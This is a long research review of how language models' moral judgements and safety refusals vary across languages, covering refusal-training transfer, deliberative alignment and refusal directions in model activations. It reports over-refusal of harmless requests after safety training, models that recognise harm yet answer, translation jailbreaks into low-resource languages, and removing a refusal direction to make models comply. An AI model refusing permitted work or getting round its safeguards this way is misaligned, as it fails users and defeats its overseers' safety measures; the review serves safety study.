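This misalignment score runs from 0 to about 2.45. Only three models, all versions of Llama 3 or 3.1, scored below 0.6. For most models, the score was not clearly related to how many people speak a language. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.58 in English and 0.37 in Luxembourgish.

The score measures how closely a model's choices resemble a population's, not whether its values are sound or stable. GPT-4o mini scored poorly partly because it always spared people over pets, while some human participants didn't. A person who always spared people would score lower for the same reason.

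### When "yes" changes its meaning

The best evidence on current models comes from *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (Huang, Lu and Cai, 2026). The study asked eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, about up to 105 short moral stories in English, Chinese, German, Japanese, Korean and French, and collected 1.1 million replies. For each story, it calculated how often a model judged the act wrong. These rates correlated at 0.88 on average for the same model in two languages, compared with 0.81 for two different models in one language. The share of "wrong" verdicts on a story differed by 0.10 on average between languages and by 0.15 between models. The choice of model therefore affected the verdicts more than the choice among these languages. Every model condemned clear violations in every language.

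They also found that negatively worded questions can make a study report a change of values that never happened, if it scores only the opening "yes" or "no". Asked "Do you not agree with what he did?", a person who disagrees may say "Yes, I disagree" or "No, I don't." Languages have different conventions for this, and models have their own patterns of answering. The opening word conflicted with the rest of the sentence in 3.3% of replies to plain questions and 31.3% of replies to negative ones, but the judgements in the full sentences hardly changed.

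Even plain questions produce a bias, which researchers can separate from the judgement by asking each question both ways. Let $q_1$ be the share of replies that call an act wrong when the question is "Was it wrong?", and $q_2$ the share that call it wrong when the question is "Was it right?":

$$s = \frac{q_1 + q_2}{2}, \qquad b = \frac{q_1 - q_2}{2}$$

If a model calls an act wrong in 60% of replies to the first question and 80% of replies to the second, its judgement $s$ is 70% and its bias $b$ is −10 points, meaning it tends to say "no". The average bias across the eight models was −11 points, and its size varied with the combination of model and language. In a study that asked only "Was it wrong?", a stronger tendency to say "no" in one language could therefore look like a more lenient morality.

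Political questionnaires have similar problems. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave the 62 statements of the Political Compass to five models, including GPT-5.2, and compared every pair of models on an economic and a social scale. Four or five of the ten pairs changed order when the questionnaire was in Spanish or French instead of English, though some of these pairs had nearly equal scores. New translations left the broad pattern intact, but other wordings and a second questionnaire changed the size of particular shifts and sometimes their direction.

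A 2026 study by Weeber and colleagues found very few differences across five European languages. However, they kept only the six of fifteen models that passed a robustness check, which may have removed most of the instability before they compared languages.

### Unstable values or local norms

Suppose a model approves of an act in German and condemns it in Korean. Its values may be unstable, or it may be adapting to the norms of people who speak Korean. *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (2024) favours adaptation because models' moral profiles varied between languages instead of following the English one everywhere. But unstable values would also produce variation. Separating the two takes more specific tests:

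| Test | A model that adapts | A model with unstable values |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about something on which the populations agree | Gives the same answer in each language | May still give different answers |
| Compare its shifts with surveys of the populations | Shifts in the direction of the surveyed difference | Shifts in unrelated directions |
| Reword the question within one language | Keeps its answer | Changes its answer about as often as after translation |

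On the first test, the agreement about clear violations in Huang and colleagues' stories counts against serious instability, at least in well-resourced languages. It doesn't show adaptation, because a model with one fixed set of values would also pass the test. The correlations show that one model resembles itself across languages more than different models answering in Korean resemble one another, which is the reverse of what we would expect if models adapted strongly to the speakers of a language.

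The results of the second test are mostly evidence against adaptation. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate how acceptable people in 90 societies find 150 everyday scenarios, such as flirting or reading a newspaper in various settings. The estimated differences between societies were less than half as large as those in the survey. For a typical scenario, the correlation between a model's estimates and the survey was only 0.23 to 0.33. Asking in the local language raised this correlation by 0.04 to 0.12. A model is unlikely to adapt to norms it can't estimate accurately, though these models may have more information about the norms than the prompts elicited.

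Language is also a poor guide to a population's values. The survey used the same Arabic questionnaire in Algeria and Saudi Arabia, and none of the four models reproduced the difference between the two countries, in English or in Arabic. To respect local norms, a model would need information about where the user lives.

*One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared the moral judgements of 13 open models, including some from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families, with those of speakers of six languages. The match was 0.75 out of 1 in English, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. If the models were adapting to each language's speakers, they should match each group about equally well. Random guessing on a two-way judgement would score around 0.5, so the Hindi result looks more like trouble with the task than a different morality.

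For the third test, Jin and colleagues reworded the car scenarios five ways in 14 languages and gave them to two Llama 3 models. At least four of the five versions got the same answer in 75.9% of cases. Rewording alone prevented that level of agreement in about a quarter of cases, so some of the variation between languages must also come from wording. In Georgian, Filipino and Maltese, Llama 3.1 70B sometimes spared pets over people, which it never did in most other languages. I see no cultural link between the three that would explain this, and the model's unsteady command of them seems a more likely cause.

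Experts disagree about whether a model should adapt its answers to each language. In *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026), 57% of medical professionals in the United States preferred adapted answers over identical ones, compared with 47% in Spain and 35% in Germany. Adaptation can't excuse the failures described in earlier sections, though, because no community of speakers thinks a model should help a stranger poison someone.

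### Harsher or more lenient, with the same priorities

*Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) separately varied the language of a story and the language in which a model reasoned about it, using English and Chinese. Nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1, judged whether the narrator of a personal dilemma was in the wrong. On 847 dilemmas from Reddit, changing the reasoning language changed how often a model blamed the narrator by an average of 7.2 percentage points, compared with 3.5 points for changing the story's language.

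However, translating the story and changing the reasoning language flipped similar numbers of individual verdicts. The flips from translation must have gone in both directions and largely cancelled out, as noise would. Changing the reasoning language had a more consistent effect, with models generally more lenient when reasoning in Chinese.

Li and colleagues then modelled each verdict from the moral concerns in the story, such as care, loyalty and equality:

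$$\log\frac{P(\text{blame})}{1-P(\text{blame})} = \beta_0 + \sum_d \beta_d m_d$$

Here $m_d$ is how prominent concern $d$ is in the story, $\beta_d$ is the weight the model gives it, and $\beta_0$ is the model's general harshness. Across the language conditions, $\beta_0$ changed, but the ranking of the weights stayed much the same, with an average correlation of 0.88. This suggests that the models kept their priorities but changed how readily they blamed people. The cause is less clear, because the prompt told models to act as native Chinese speakers, which may have led them to role-play, and their reasoning in Chinese was only about a quarter as long.

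### The foreign-language effect in people

People can also judge moral dilemmas differently in a foreign language, as Costa, Foucart and colleagues (2014) found in *Your Morals Depend on Language*. The usual test compares two ways of killing one person to save five: diverting a runaway trolley, and pushing a bystander off a footbridge into its path. Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian (2015), in *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment*, found that a foreign language made people more willing to approve of the push but had no such effect on the diversion.

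*Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, reports that a meta-analysis found the effect only in dilemmas that involve direct contact with the victim, and that even there it was below the conventional threshold for a small effect.

Its cause is uncertain too. One theory is that a foreign language dulls emotion. Geipel and colleagues found weaker emotions in both dilemmas, but these didn't explain the change in judgement. They propose instead that people have less access to social and moral norms in a foreign language. This resembles the explanation that a model recognises harm less well in an unfamiliar format. However, *Thinking in a Non-native Language* describes experiments in which a foreign language made people less susceptible to how a problem was worded, so it doesn't simply make their thinking worse.

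A shift of a few points on a hard dilemma is weak evidence that a model's values are shallow, because bilingual people show such shifts too.

The effect in humans is small and appears on questions that divide thoughtful people. In 2023, translating plainly harmful requests into Zulu got GPT-4 to answer about half of them, and the human studies show no change that large on clear cases. Models also learn languages differently from people, so similar patterns of answers may have different causes.

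### Whether stated values predict behaviour

A model that condemns an act in six languages may still help someone do it. Earlier experiments found two problems that a questionnaire would have missed. Some models recognised a harm and assisted anyway, and some spoke well of African Americans but judged writers of African American English harshly.

Several studies compare what models say they value with what they choose. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) gave ten models and a group of people a standard values questionnaire, then asked them to choose actions in everyday scenarios. The values reflected in the models' choices were almost identical across companies and countries of origin, with correlations near 1.0. Yet model families differ greatly in how often they answer harmful requests, so scenario choices like these are probably weak evidence of how often a model refuses. *Mind the Value-Action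 Gap* (2025) uses a similar design, covering 12 countries and 11 topics. In both studies, the "action" is an option the model picks from a written list, which is closer to a statement than to behaviour.

Asking models to predict their own conduct doesn't solve the problem. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked models in how many of 100 similar situations they would take a given action, and concluded that models' descriptions of themselves are generic.

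A 2026 Anthropic analysis of 309,815 real conversations grouped thousands of values that Claude expressed into four broad dimensions. According to hilaryan's *One Model, Many Personalities*, Claude was warmer in Hindi, more challenging in English and Russian, and more deferential in Arabic. The Decoder reports that the four dimensions captured only about 15% of the variation left after accounting for the task, the topic and the user's own values. Another Claude model labelled the values, and Anthropic couldn't fully rule out that it labelled them differently in some languages.

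Claude Mythos Preview handled harmful requests almost identically across languages including Arabic, which eases the worry that Claude's greater deference in Arabic makes it more willing to go along with such requests. A model's manner can evidently vary between languages without a matching change in what it refuses.

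## Training experiments on formats the model never saw

When a commercial model refuses a harmful request in Welsh, outsiders can't tell whether its refusals depend on meaning or its safety data contained Welsh refusals. Researchers who do the safety training themselves know which formats it included. They measure harmful compliance in many formats, train the model to refuse in some of them, and then measure all of them again. If harmful compliance also falls in the held-out formats, the model has learned something that isn't tied to the training formats.

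Rates often differ between formats before training, so the proportional fall is usually the fairest comparison:

$$\text{fall} = 1 - \frac{h_{\text{after}}}{h_{\text{before}}}$$

Suppose training cuts harmful compliance from 20% to 2% in the trained languages and from 10% to 5% in the held-out ones. These are relative reductions of 90% and 50%, so a little more than half of the effect carried over to the held-out languages.

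The researchers also need harmless requests in the held-out formats, to check whether the model simply refuses everything in them. A chat model may already have learned to refuse in the held-out languages during its developer's training, so a model that has only been pretrained is a cleaner starting point.

### English training and toxic writing

In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) trained models only in English and tested whether they wrote less toxic text in other languages. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better of two continuations of the same text more likely relative to the worse one. The training set had 24,576 prompts, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation.

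The models tested, all now old, each continued about 1,000 provocative prompts in each of 17 languages, 25 times per prompt. The table shows the share of prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation.

| Model | Before English training | After English training |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| BLOOM 1.7B | 45.6% | 6.3% |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 49.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 55.5% | 21.4% |
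| Llama 3 8B | 64.2% | 20.1% |
| Aya-23 8B | 56.8% | 23.2% |

The larger models improved less, probably because the experimenters adjusted under 2% of their parameters but retrained the two smallest models in full. Every model's text became somewhat less fluent.

To find out why English training worked in other languages, Li and colleagues looked inside mGPT. Part of each layer in such a model adds up the contributions of thousands of units called neurons:

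$$\text{output}(x) = \sum_j \sigma(k_j \cdot x)\, v_j$$

Here $x$ is the model's internal state at one point in the text, $k_j$ is the pattern that neuron $j$ responds to, and $\sigma$ is a function that mostly lets through positive matches. When the neuron is active, it adds the vector $v_j$, which makes certain next words more likely.

The experimenters found that 36 of 196,608 neurons were active on toxic prompts and pushed the model towards toxic text. Many of them responded to prompts in several languages, and some promoted words with the same meaning in several languages. Turning these neurons down by hand cut average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1. DPO training in English had also made them less active in every language, so the training apparently carried over because it changed parts of the model that the languages share.

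Li and colleagues could also partly predict which languages the drop in toxicity would carry over to. Using 200 prompts and their translations, they measured how often the model's internal representation of a sentence was closest to that of its English equivalent. The more often this happened in a language, the more toxicity fell in that language. The correlation was 0.73, which accounts for about half of the variation between languages.

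Spanish, Dutch and other relatives of English did best on both measures. Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech improved least, but mGPT was also trained on the least text in those four, so the effect of similar representations is hard to separate from that of more training text. The toxicity scorer didn't support low-resource languages, so the experiment left out the languages where refusals fail most often.

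### English training and refusals

Refusal training has carried over less well. Neuwinger and colleagues cite RefusEU, a 2026 dataset of refusals in twelve European languages, as evidence that English-only refusal training transfers unevenly. In DPO experiments with this dataset, training in English alone didn't ensure that models refused in the other languages, even for the same categories of harm. Training in several languages improved safety without lowering scores on a multilingual knowledge test.

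Both experiments used DPO, so the training method doesn't explain the difference. The tasks are a more likely cause. A model can write less toxic text by avoiding certain ideas and words, without judging what the user wants. To refuse a request, it has to recognise the harmful purpose, often from a small detail, and then produce a different kind of reply.

The starting models also differed. Li and colleagues mostly used pretrained models, which had a lot of toxicity that training could remove. The public RefusEU model started as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a chat model that already refused most harmful requests.

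The two experiments also had different standards for success. Li and colleagues tested whether toxicity fell, and the RefusEU experiments tested whether English training was enough. After English training, Llama 3 still produced toxic text for a fifth of the prompts, so it would have failed the second standard. The results don't really conflict, since English training can help in other languages without making a model safe in them.

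The remaining gap can be large. Neuwinger and colleagues found that Olmo 3 7B, whose published safety data has little variety of language, answered 1.3% of harmful requests in English and an average of 21.5% across 60 languages.

They also ran the public RefusEU model on MultiJail. It gave almost no harmful answers in any language, while the original Llama averaged 3.3% outside English. Italian is the only European language among MultiJail's nine non-English languages, so the training seems to have transferred to languages as distant as Thai and Swahili. But there was no matching test on harmless requests, so the model could also be refusing everything.

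### Training in 44 languages and testing in 60

Neuwinger and colleagues' training experiment included harmless requests as well as harmful ones. They used their templates to turn 2,000 harmful English requests into training data in 44 languages. The full set had about 208,000 harmful examples and 201,000 harmless ones. Many of the harmless examples came from filling the same templates with innocent words. Most of the rest of the training data was general instructions.

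The models first learned to imitate good answers, then trained with direct preference optimization (DPO) on answers they had written themselves. For Apertus, 91% of the DPO pairs trained the model to answer harmless requests. The test requests came from a separate list, HarmBench. Of the 60 test languages, 16 did not appear in the new training data.

The table compares the original chat models with the versions that had both stages of training. It excludes English. The over-refusal figures are averages of the rates for individual languages, some of which are based on few replies.

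| Model | Harmful compliance, trained languages | Harmful compliance, held-out languages | Over-refusal, trained languages | Over-refusal, held-out languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.2% → 1.1% | 11.0% → 2.3% | 11.4% → 6.5% | 6.9% → 5.7% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 24.3% → 2.8% | 15.1% → 3.3% | 2.6% → 22.1% | 2.3% → 14.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0% → 2.0% | 16.0% → 2.1% | 4.6% → 4.8% | 4.0% → 6.8% |

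Harmful compliance fell by 78–87% in the held-out languages, nearly as much as in the trained ones (88–89%). Neuwinger and colleagues conclude that the models learned to refuse in a way that transfers across languages, instead of learning to refuse in each language separately.

Some of the held-out languages were an easy test. Bosnian is nearly the same as Croatian and Serbian, which were in the training data, and Galician is close to Portuguese. But Basque and Georgian have no close relatives in the training set, and Apertus's harmful compliance still fell from 13.7% to 1.7% in Basque and to 1.3% in Georgian.

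The main exceptions for Apertus were Hausa, where harmful compliance only fell from 11.1% to 6.9%, and Zulu, where it fell from 12.4% to 9.7%. Harmful compliance in the other held-out languages averaged 1.4% after training. In Swahili, Yoruba and Amharic, which were in the training data, the rate fell to between 1.2% and 1.4%. So Apertus could learn to refuse in African languages with little text, but it needed examples in the language itself. This fits Li and colleagues' finding if Apertus represents Hausa and Zulu less similarly to the other languages. Harmful compliance in Zulu fell much more in Llama (26.9% to 6.4%) and Olmo (16.7% to 3.2%), so the weakness depends on the model as well as the language.

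Refusal can transfer between languages and still be shallow. If a model represents "bomb" in much the same way in every language, it could learn to refuse whenever that concept appears, and this crude rule would transfer to Basque as easily as a real understanding of harm. The harmless requests help distinguish the two. Olmo's over-refusal rose sharply in both groups of languages, so it probably learned, in part, to refuse anything that resembled the harmful templates. Apertus refused fewer harmless requests than before, even in the held-out languages, which is much better evidence that it learned to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

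The actual rate of over-refusal may be lower than these figures, because many of the refusals were partial and the safety experts who checked the prompts disputed about a third of the "harmless" labels.

Earlier safety training by the models' developers probably doesn't explain the transfer. When Neuwinger and colleagues started from the pretrained version of Apertus, harmful compliance after both stages averaged 1.5% across all 60 languages. Even if all the harmful answers had been in the 16 held-out languages, the average for those languages would have been under 6%.

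The training seems to have backfired for Olmo in Amharic, one of the trained languages, where its harmful compliance rose from 5.8% to 23.1%. Olmo may have barely been able to write Amharic before the training, and learned to answer from the many harmless examples faster than it learned to refuse. The training also made all three models worse at mathematics. Llama's score on a set of school problems fell from 84.0% to 68.5%.

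### Safe reasoning followed by unsafe answers

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ACTR*, tested Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 12B in English and six other languages. They found that reasoning models' ability to work out what a request means before they answer often isn't enough to remove the need for examples in every language. Reasoning models often reason in English even when the prompt is in another language.

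One experiment replaced a model's reasoning about a translated request with the reasoning it had written for the English original. If poorer reasoning caused the failures in other languages, this should have reduced harmful compliance. But the average rate on MultiJail fell only from 16.1% to 16.0% for Qwen and from 8.4% to 8.0% for Gemma.

They also counted how often a judge rated the reasoning safe but the answer unsafe. For Qwen, this happened on under 0.5% of MultiJail requests in English but 6.7% in Nepali. For Gemma, it rose from 1.9% in English to 6.7% in Bengali.

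This mismatch accounts for only some of the failures. Qwen gave harmful answers to 27.6% of the Nepali requests, and in about three quarters of those cases the judge hadn't rated the reasoning safe either. For Gemma, the mismatch occurred in about half to two thirds of the harmful answers in each language other than English.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models make less use of their reasoning when they answer in these languages. As a model writes each word, a mechanism called attention gathers information from the earlier text. They measured the share that came from the reasoning:

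$$r = \frac{\lVert o_{\text{reasoning}} \rVert^2}{\lVert o_{\text{all}} \rVert^2}$$

Here $o_{\text{all}}$ is the full attention output at that point and $o_{\text{reasoning}}$ is the part that comes from the reasoning. Harmful compliance tended to increase as $r$ fell further below its English value, though not in every case. This is only a correlation, but it fits the result of swapping the reasoning.

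Their remedy, ACTR, finds neurons that matter more to the answer when the model reasons than when reasoning is off, and trains only those neurons. A judge model labels the reasoning and the answer as safe or unsafe, and the model receives a reward when the labels agree. Zhang and colleagues report that this lowered harmful compliance more than competing methods did, that the gains extended to languages not used in training, and that the models still refused few harmless requests.

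The method rewards consistency, not safety, so a model that reasons toward a harmful answer and then gives it also earns the reward. The method therefore relies on the reasoning already being mostly safe. It suits Gemma's failures better than Qwen's, most of which followed reasoning that wasn't safe.

A simpler remedy may be to vary the language of the reasoning. BlueDot Impact's *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not “Just Translate the Prompt”* argues that training a model on English reasoning alone creates a mismatch when it answers in another language. It recommends testing whether translating the reasoning as well as the prompts helps. The post presents its explanation as an interpretation, and the evidence comes from one base model and five languages.

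### Deliberative alignment

ACTR strengthens the link between a model's reasoning and its answer. Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in December 2024 for its o-series reasoning models, tries to improve the reasoning itself by teaching the model the text of a safety policy. It has four steps:

1. Developers train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. They give the model requests that raise safety questions, along with the relevant policy text. The model reasons about the policy and answers. A judge model that can see the policy filters out poor examples, and the developers delete the policy text from the rest.
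3. The model trains on these examples. It has to produce reasoning that refers to a policy it can no longer see, so it learns what the policy contains as well as how to apply it.
4. In reinforcement learning, the model answers more requests, and the judge scores the answers against the policy.

Older methods use a written policy only to decide which answers to reward. The model never sees the policy, so it has to infer the standard from examples and may learn a cruder rule. In Kim and Kim's experiment, for instance, models became warier of the word "shoot". A rule stated in words applies whatever the format of the request, so a rule against helping people evade the police also covers a request in ROT13, if the model decodes it first, as o1 did in OpenAI's example.

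OpenAI reports that the method generalises strongly to safety scenarios unlike those in training. Guan and colleagues (2024) tested this on format shifts by leaving all encoded and non-English examples out of the safety training, and the model still did about as well on such prompts. Its refusals could still be shallow, because a model that decodes or translates a request could be reacting to English words in its own reasoning. OpenAI also found in other work that training good behaviour in one domain improved alignment in unrelated domains, but that tests a change of subject rather than a change of format.

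#### Doubts about how deep it goes

In the blog post *On Deliberative Alignment*, Zvi points out that the attacks in OpenAI's tests were essentially designed for models without this training. New attacks could target the reasoning itself. This matters for format shifts because a reasoning model may easily see through a familiar encoding, but an attacker can choose a format that makes its reasoning go wrong.

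His larger objection is that the method helps a model avoid mistakes within a fixed set of written rules, but doesn't give good values to a model that lacks them. The worry is reasonable, but format shifts can't test it, because a model that applied a bad policy consistently in every language would pass.

Astral Codex Ten's *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* also leaves open how deep the effect goes. It notes that the model scored only about 95% on one of OpenAI's benchmarks, so the method didn't make even ordinary chat refusals fully reliable. These criticisms concern OpenAI's early reasoning models, which are now old.

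Researchers have since adapted the method to open models. *STAR-1* (2025) supplied policies for eight categories of harm, drawing on the published rules of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. Each policy states an objective and how to respond.

Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, tested a common variant in which a stronger reasoning model (the teacher) writes the examples and a weaker model (the student) learns from them. The six students had 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. A larger or safer teacher didn't reliably produce a safer student.

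The students also behaved inconsistently. Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight answers to each harmful request. For many of the requests that a student had answered harmfully on a single try, more than half of the eight answers were safe. The students had evidently learned how to respond safely but didn't always do it.

A student's next-token probabilities and its internal state at the end of an answer were closer to those of the model before the training when the answer was unsafe than when it was safe. Pathmanathan and Huang therefore had each student write eight answers and kept the one whose internal state was furthest from the original model's. This cut harmful compliance by an average of 28–35%, depending on the benchmark, but also somewhat reduced general ability. The method still helped after reinforcement learning.

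This suggests that the training added a new habit without fully replacing the old one. If so, an unfamiliar format might make a student more likely to return to its old behaviour. However, the experiment tested known jailbreak prompts, not new languages or encodings. Its results also may not apply to OpenAI's models, which are much larger and learn from their own reasoning instead of a teacher's.

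### Which kinds of training carry over

Good evidence supports training on a variety of formats, at least for models that answer without reasoning first. In a direct comparison in the RefusEU experiments, multilingual training did better than English-only training. Neuwinger and colleagues didn't test English-only training, so their results show that training in many languages transfers, but not how many languages are needed. The training data also has to include harmless requests. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests written in the past tense, the model became safer but also refused more harmless requests.

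Shared representations seem to affect where the training carries over. This would explain why refusal training in Apertus carried over to Basque but hardly to Zulu. However, Li and colleagues measured representations for toxic writing, and Neuwinger and colleagues didn't measure them at all, so this explanation is still a plausible guess for refusals.

Explicit reasoning may reduce the need for varied formats in safety training. OpenAI's model coped with encoded and non-English prompts even though its safety training included none, presumably because it could work out the request and then apply the policy. But reasoning isn't enough by itself, since Qwen and Gemma sometimes recognised a harmful request and then gave a harmful answer anyway. Reasoning probably helps most when training also makes the answer follow from it.

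Apart from OpenAI's test, the experiments with held-out formats covered only new languages. People write billions of sentences in most of these languages, and pretraining gives a model many chances to connect them with English. It gives no such chances for a newly invented cipher, so a model that answers without reasoning first might extend its refusals from Croatian to Bosnian but not to the cipher. Researchers could test this by training such a model to refuse in many languages and then giving it harmful requests in ciphers that it can read but has never seen in safety training.

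## What the model's internal states show

When a model answers a harmful request in Yoruba that it refuses in English, it may have failed to detect the harm, or it may have detected the harm but still answered. The reply looks the same in both cases, but with an open model, researchers can look for the difference in its activations. They can also change the activations and see whether the answer changes.

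### Finding and testing a refusal direction

Ifebi and colleagues computed their refusal direction by comparing requests that a model refused with requests that it answered. The standard method instead compares the average activations for a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones:

$$r = \bar h_{\text{harmful}} - \bar h_{\text{harmless}}$$

A request's score is again its projection onto this direction, and a high score places it towards the harmful side.

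A direction in the model's internal activity can separate harmful requests from harmless ones without affecting the model's decisions. If the harmful requests were longer on average, for example, the direction might partly measure length. Researchers therefore test whether changing the activity along the direction changes the model's behavior. If the model stops refusing when they remove that activity, its refusals depended on it. If the model refuses requests it used to answer when they add that activity, the activity is enough to cause refusal. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) introduced this approach, using chat models with up to 72 billion parameters.

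Neither test shows why the model refuses, since a direction that only made the word "sorry" more likely could pass both. The definition also leaves unclear whether the difference between the averages represents harm, refusal or a mixture, because a well-trained model refuses nearly all the harmful requests in the English set.

### One direction in fourteen languages

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, tested whether a direction found in one language controls refusal in others. They built PolyRefuse, a set of harmful and harmless English requests with machine translations into 13 languages. They then gave three small models from 2024 the same 572 harmful requests in each language. The table shows the results for three of the languages and a measure of how well the model's activations separated harmful from harmless requests.

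| Model | Compliance, English | Compliance, German | Compliance, Yoruba | Separation, English | Separation, German | Separation, Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.9% | 3.5% | 82.9% | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.6% | 13.5% | 74.0% | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4% | 1.4% | 56.6% | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.23 |

Compliance here means that the model didn't refuse, so the Yoruba figures probably include some garbled replies.

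Removing the English direction sharply raised compliance in the other languages. Removing directions taken from German, Chinese or Thai worked about as well, bringing compliance to around 90% or more in every language where the models had refused reliably. Adding the English direction lowered compliance, and for Gemma it cut compliance to zero in most languages. So these models don't have a separate refusal mechanism for each language, which may be why refusal training in some languages carries over to others.

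The English direction seems to partly work in Yoruba, although Wang and colleagues conclude that it transfers only between *safety-aligned* languages, meaning those in which a model already refuses reliably. In their experiments, adding it cut Gemma's compliance in Yoruba from 58% to 28%, and removing it raised compliance from 57% to 87%. Gemma therefore seems to have refused through the same mechanism in both languages.

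#### Why refusal still fails

If the mechanism is shared, something else must explain why the models refuse so rarely in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues argue that the models don't separate harmful requests from harmless ones clearly enough outside English. They measured this with the silhouette score:

$$\text{silhouette} = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

For each request, $a$ is the average distance to the other requests in its own group, and $b$ is the average distance to the requests in the other group. An average score near 1 means the two groups are tight and far apart, and an average score near 0 means they overlap.

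The scores were highest in English, as this explanation predicts, but the Yoruba scores don't fit it. In Llama and Qwen, Yoruba had a higher silhouette score than German, although both models refused most harmful requests in German and few in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the harmful Yoruba requests forming a compact group. A more basic problem is that the silhouette score uses distance in every dimension, so two groups can score poorly and still be easy to tell apart along the one direction that controls refusal.

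Another of their results is more convincing. The activations for harmful requests that the models answered lay between those for harmless requests and those for harmful requests that the models refused. When the experimenters moved these activations towards the refused group, the models refused nearly all of the requests. The position of the activations therefore affected whether the models refused, whatever caused that position.

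### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in PolyRefuse. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) added three more. In its tests, Qwen2.5 14B complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik.

Such high rates create a ceiling effect. Removing a direction can raise compliance in Tajik by at most eight points, so even a perfect transfer would look weak. Ivanova therefore divided each rise by the largest rise possible:

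$$\Delta = \frac{c_{\text{after}} - c_{\text{before}}}{1 - c_{\text{before}}}$$

Removing the English direction raised compliance in Tajik from 92.0% to 99.1%, which is 89% of the maximum possible increase. The table gives $\Delta$ for each pair of languages.

| Source of the direction | Effect in English | Effect in Belarusian | Effect in Bashkir | Effect in Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
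| Belarusian | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| Tajik | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Bashkir | 0.01 | 0.26 | −1.30 | −0.91 |

Transfer is therefore a matter of degree. Ivanova concludes that the Bashkir and Tajik directions don't reliably affect refusal in any language. This is too strong for Tajik, whose direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 24.7% to 71.9%. The large negative numbers also exaggerate the effects, because the correction magnifies small changes when there is little room for change. For instance, the −0.91 is a fall of about seven points.

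The direction from Bashkir could be poor even if the shared mechanism is present when the model reads Bashkir. The model rarely refuses in that language, so the difference between its harmful and harmless averages may contain little related to refusal. Adding the English direction is a better test, and it cut compliance from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. Ivanova calls these effects partial, but the English direction produced refusals for about half of the requests. The figures cover only harmful requests, so they don't show whether the model would also have refused harmless ones.

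Ivanova's separation scores fit Wang and colleagues' explanation better than their own scores do. Hers were 0.356 in English, 0.169 in Belarusian, 0.085 in Yoruba, 0.065 in Tajik and 0.046 in Bashkir, nearly the same order as the refusal rates. However, she measured all five at the layer chosen for English. The Bashkir direction resembled the English one most at later layers and the Tajik direction at earlier ones, so some of the low scores may come from measuring at the wrong layer. The model may also barely understand Bashkir, which has about 1.1 million native speakers, and the experiment did not control for comprehension.

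### Requests that miss the English refusal region

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, reach a conclusion that seems to contradict Wang and colleagues. They translated harmful requests into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, and native speakers corrected the translations and wrote a localised version of each. The experimenters then measured how much of the English refusal direction appeared in the difference between harmful and harmless requests in each language:

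$$\text{retained} = \frac{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_{\ell}}{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_{\text{en}}} = \cos\theta \times \frac{\lVert r_\ell \rVert}{\lVert r_{\text{en}} \rVert}$$

Here $r_{\text{en}}$ is the English direction, $r_\ell$ is the matching difference in language $\ell$, and $\theta$ is the angle between them. The result is 100% if the two are identical and 0% if they are perpendicular.

For Mistral, Llama and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the retained share at a middle layer was between −8% and 9% in eleven of twelve combinations of model and language. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%. Llama's Swahili direction had a cosine similarity of 0.46 with its English direction and was about 59% as long.

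Within each language, the directions for the literal and localised requests were almost identical, with cosine similarities from 0.95 to 0.996. Oppong and colleagues infer that the models encode the meaning of the requests, but that this information doesn't reach the refusal mechanism.

The high cosines are weak support for this. The experimenters computed both directions by subtracting the same average of harmless requests, and each localised request was an edited version of the literal one, so the two directions would tend to be similar even if the model understood little. Native speakers who read the replies judged that the models understood Twi and Amharic poorly. The replies contained a lot of repetition and some corrupted script. Better evidence comes from a fluent Swahili reply in which Mistral complied with a harmful request it had clearly understood, but this is a single example.

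Oppong and colleagues also found that the models gave stock refusals a probability of only about 1%. This isn't a refusal rate, because a model can decline using different wording. The researchers didn't change any activations, and they describe their evidence as correlational.

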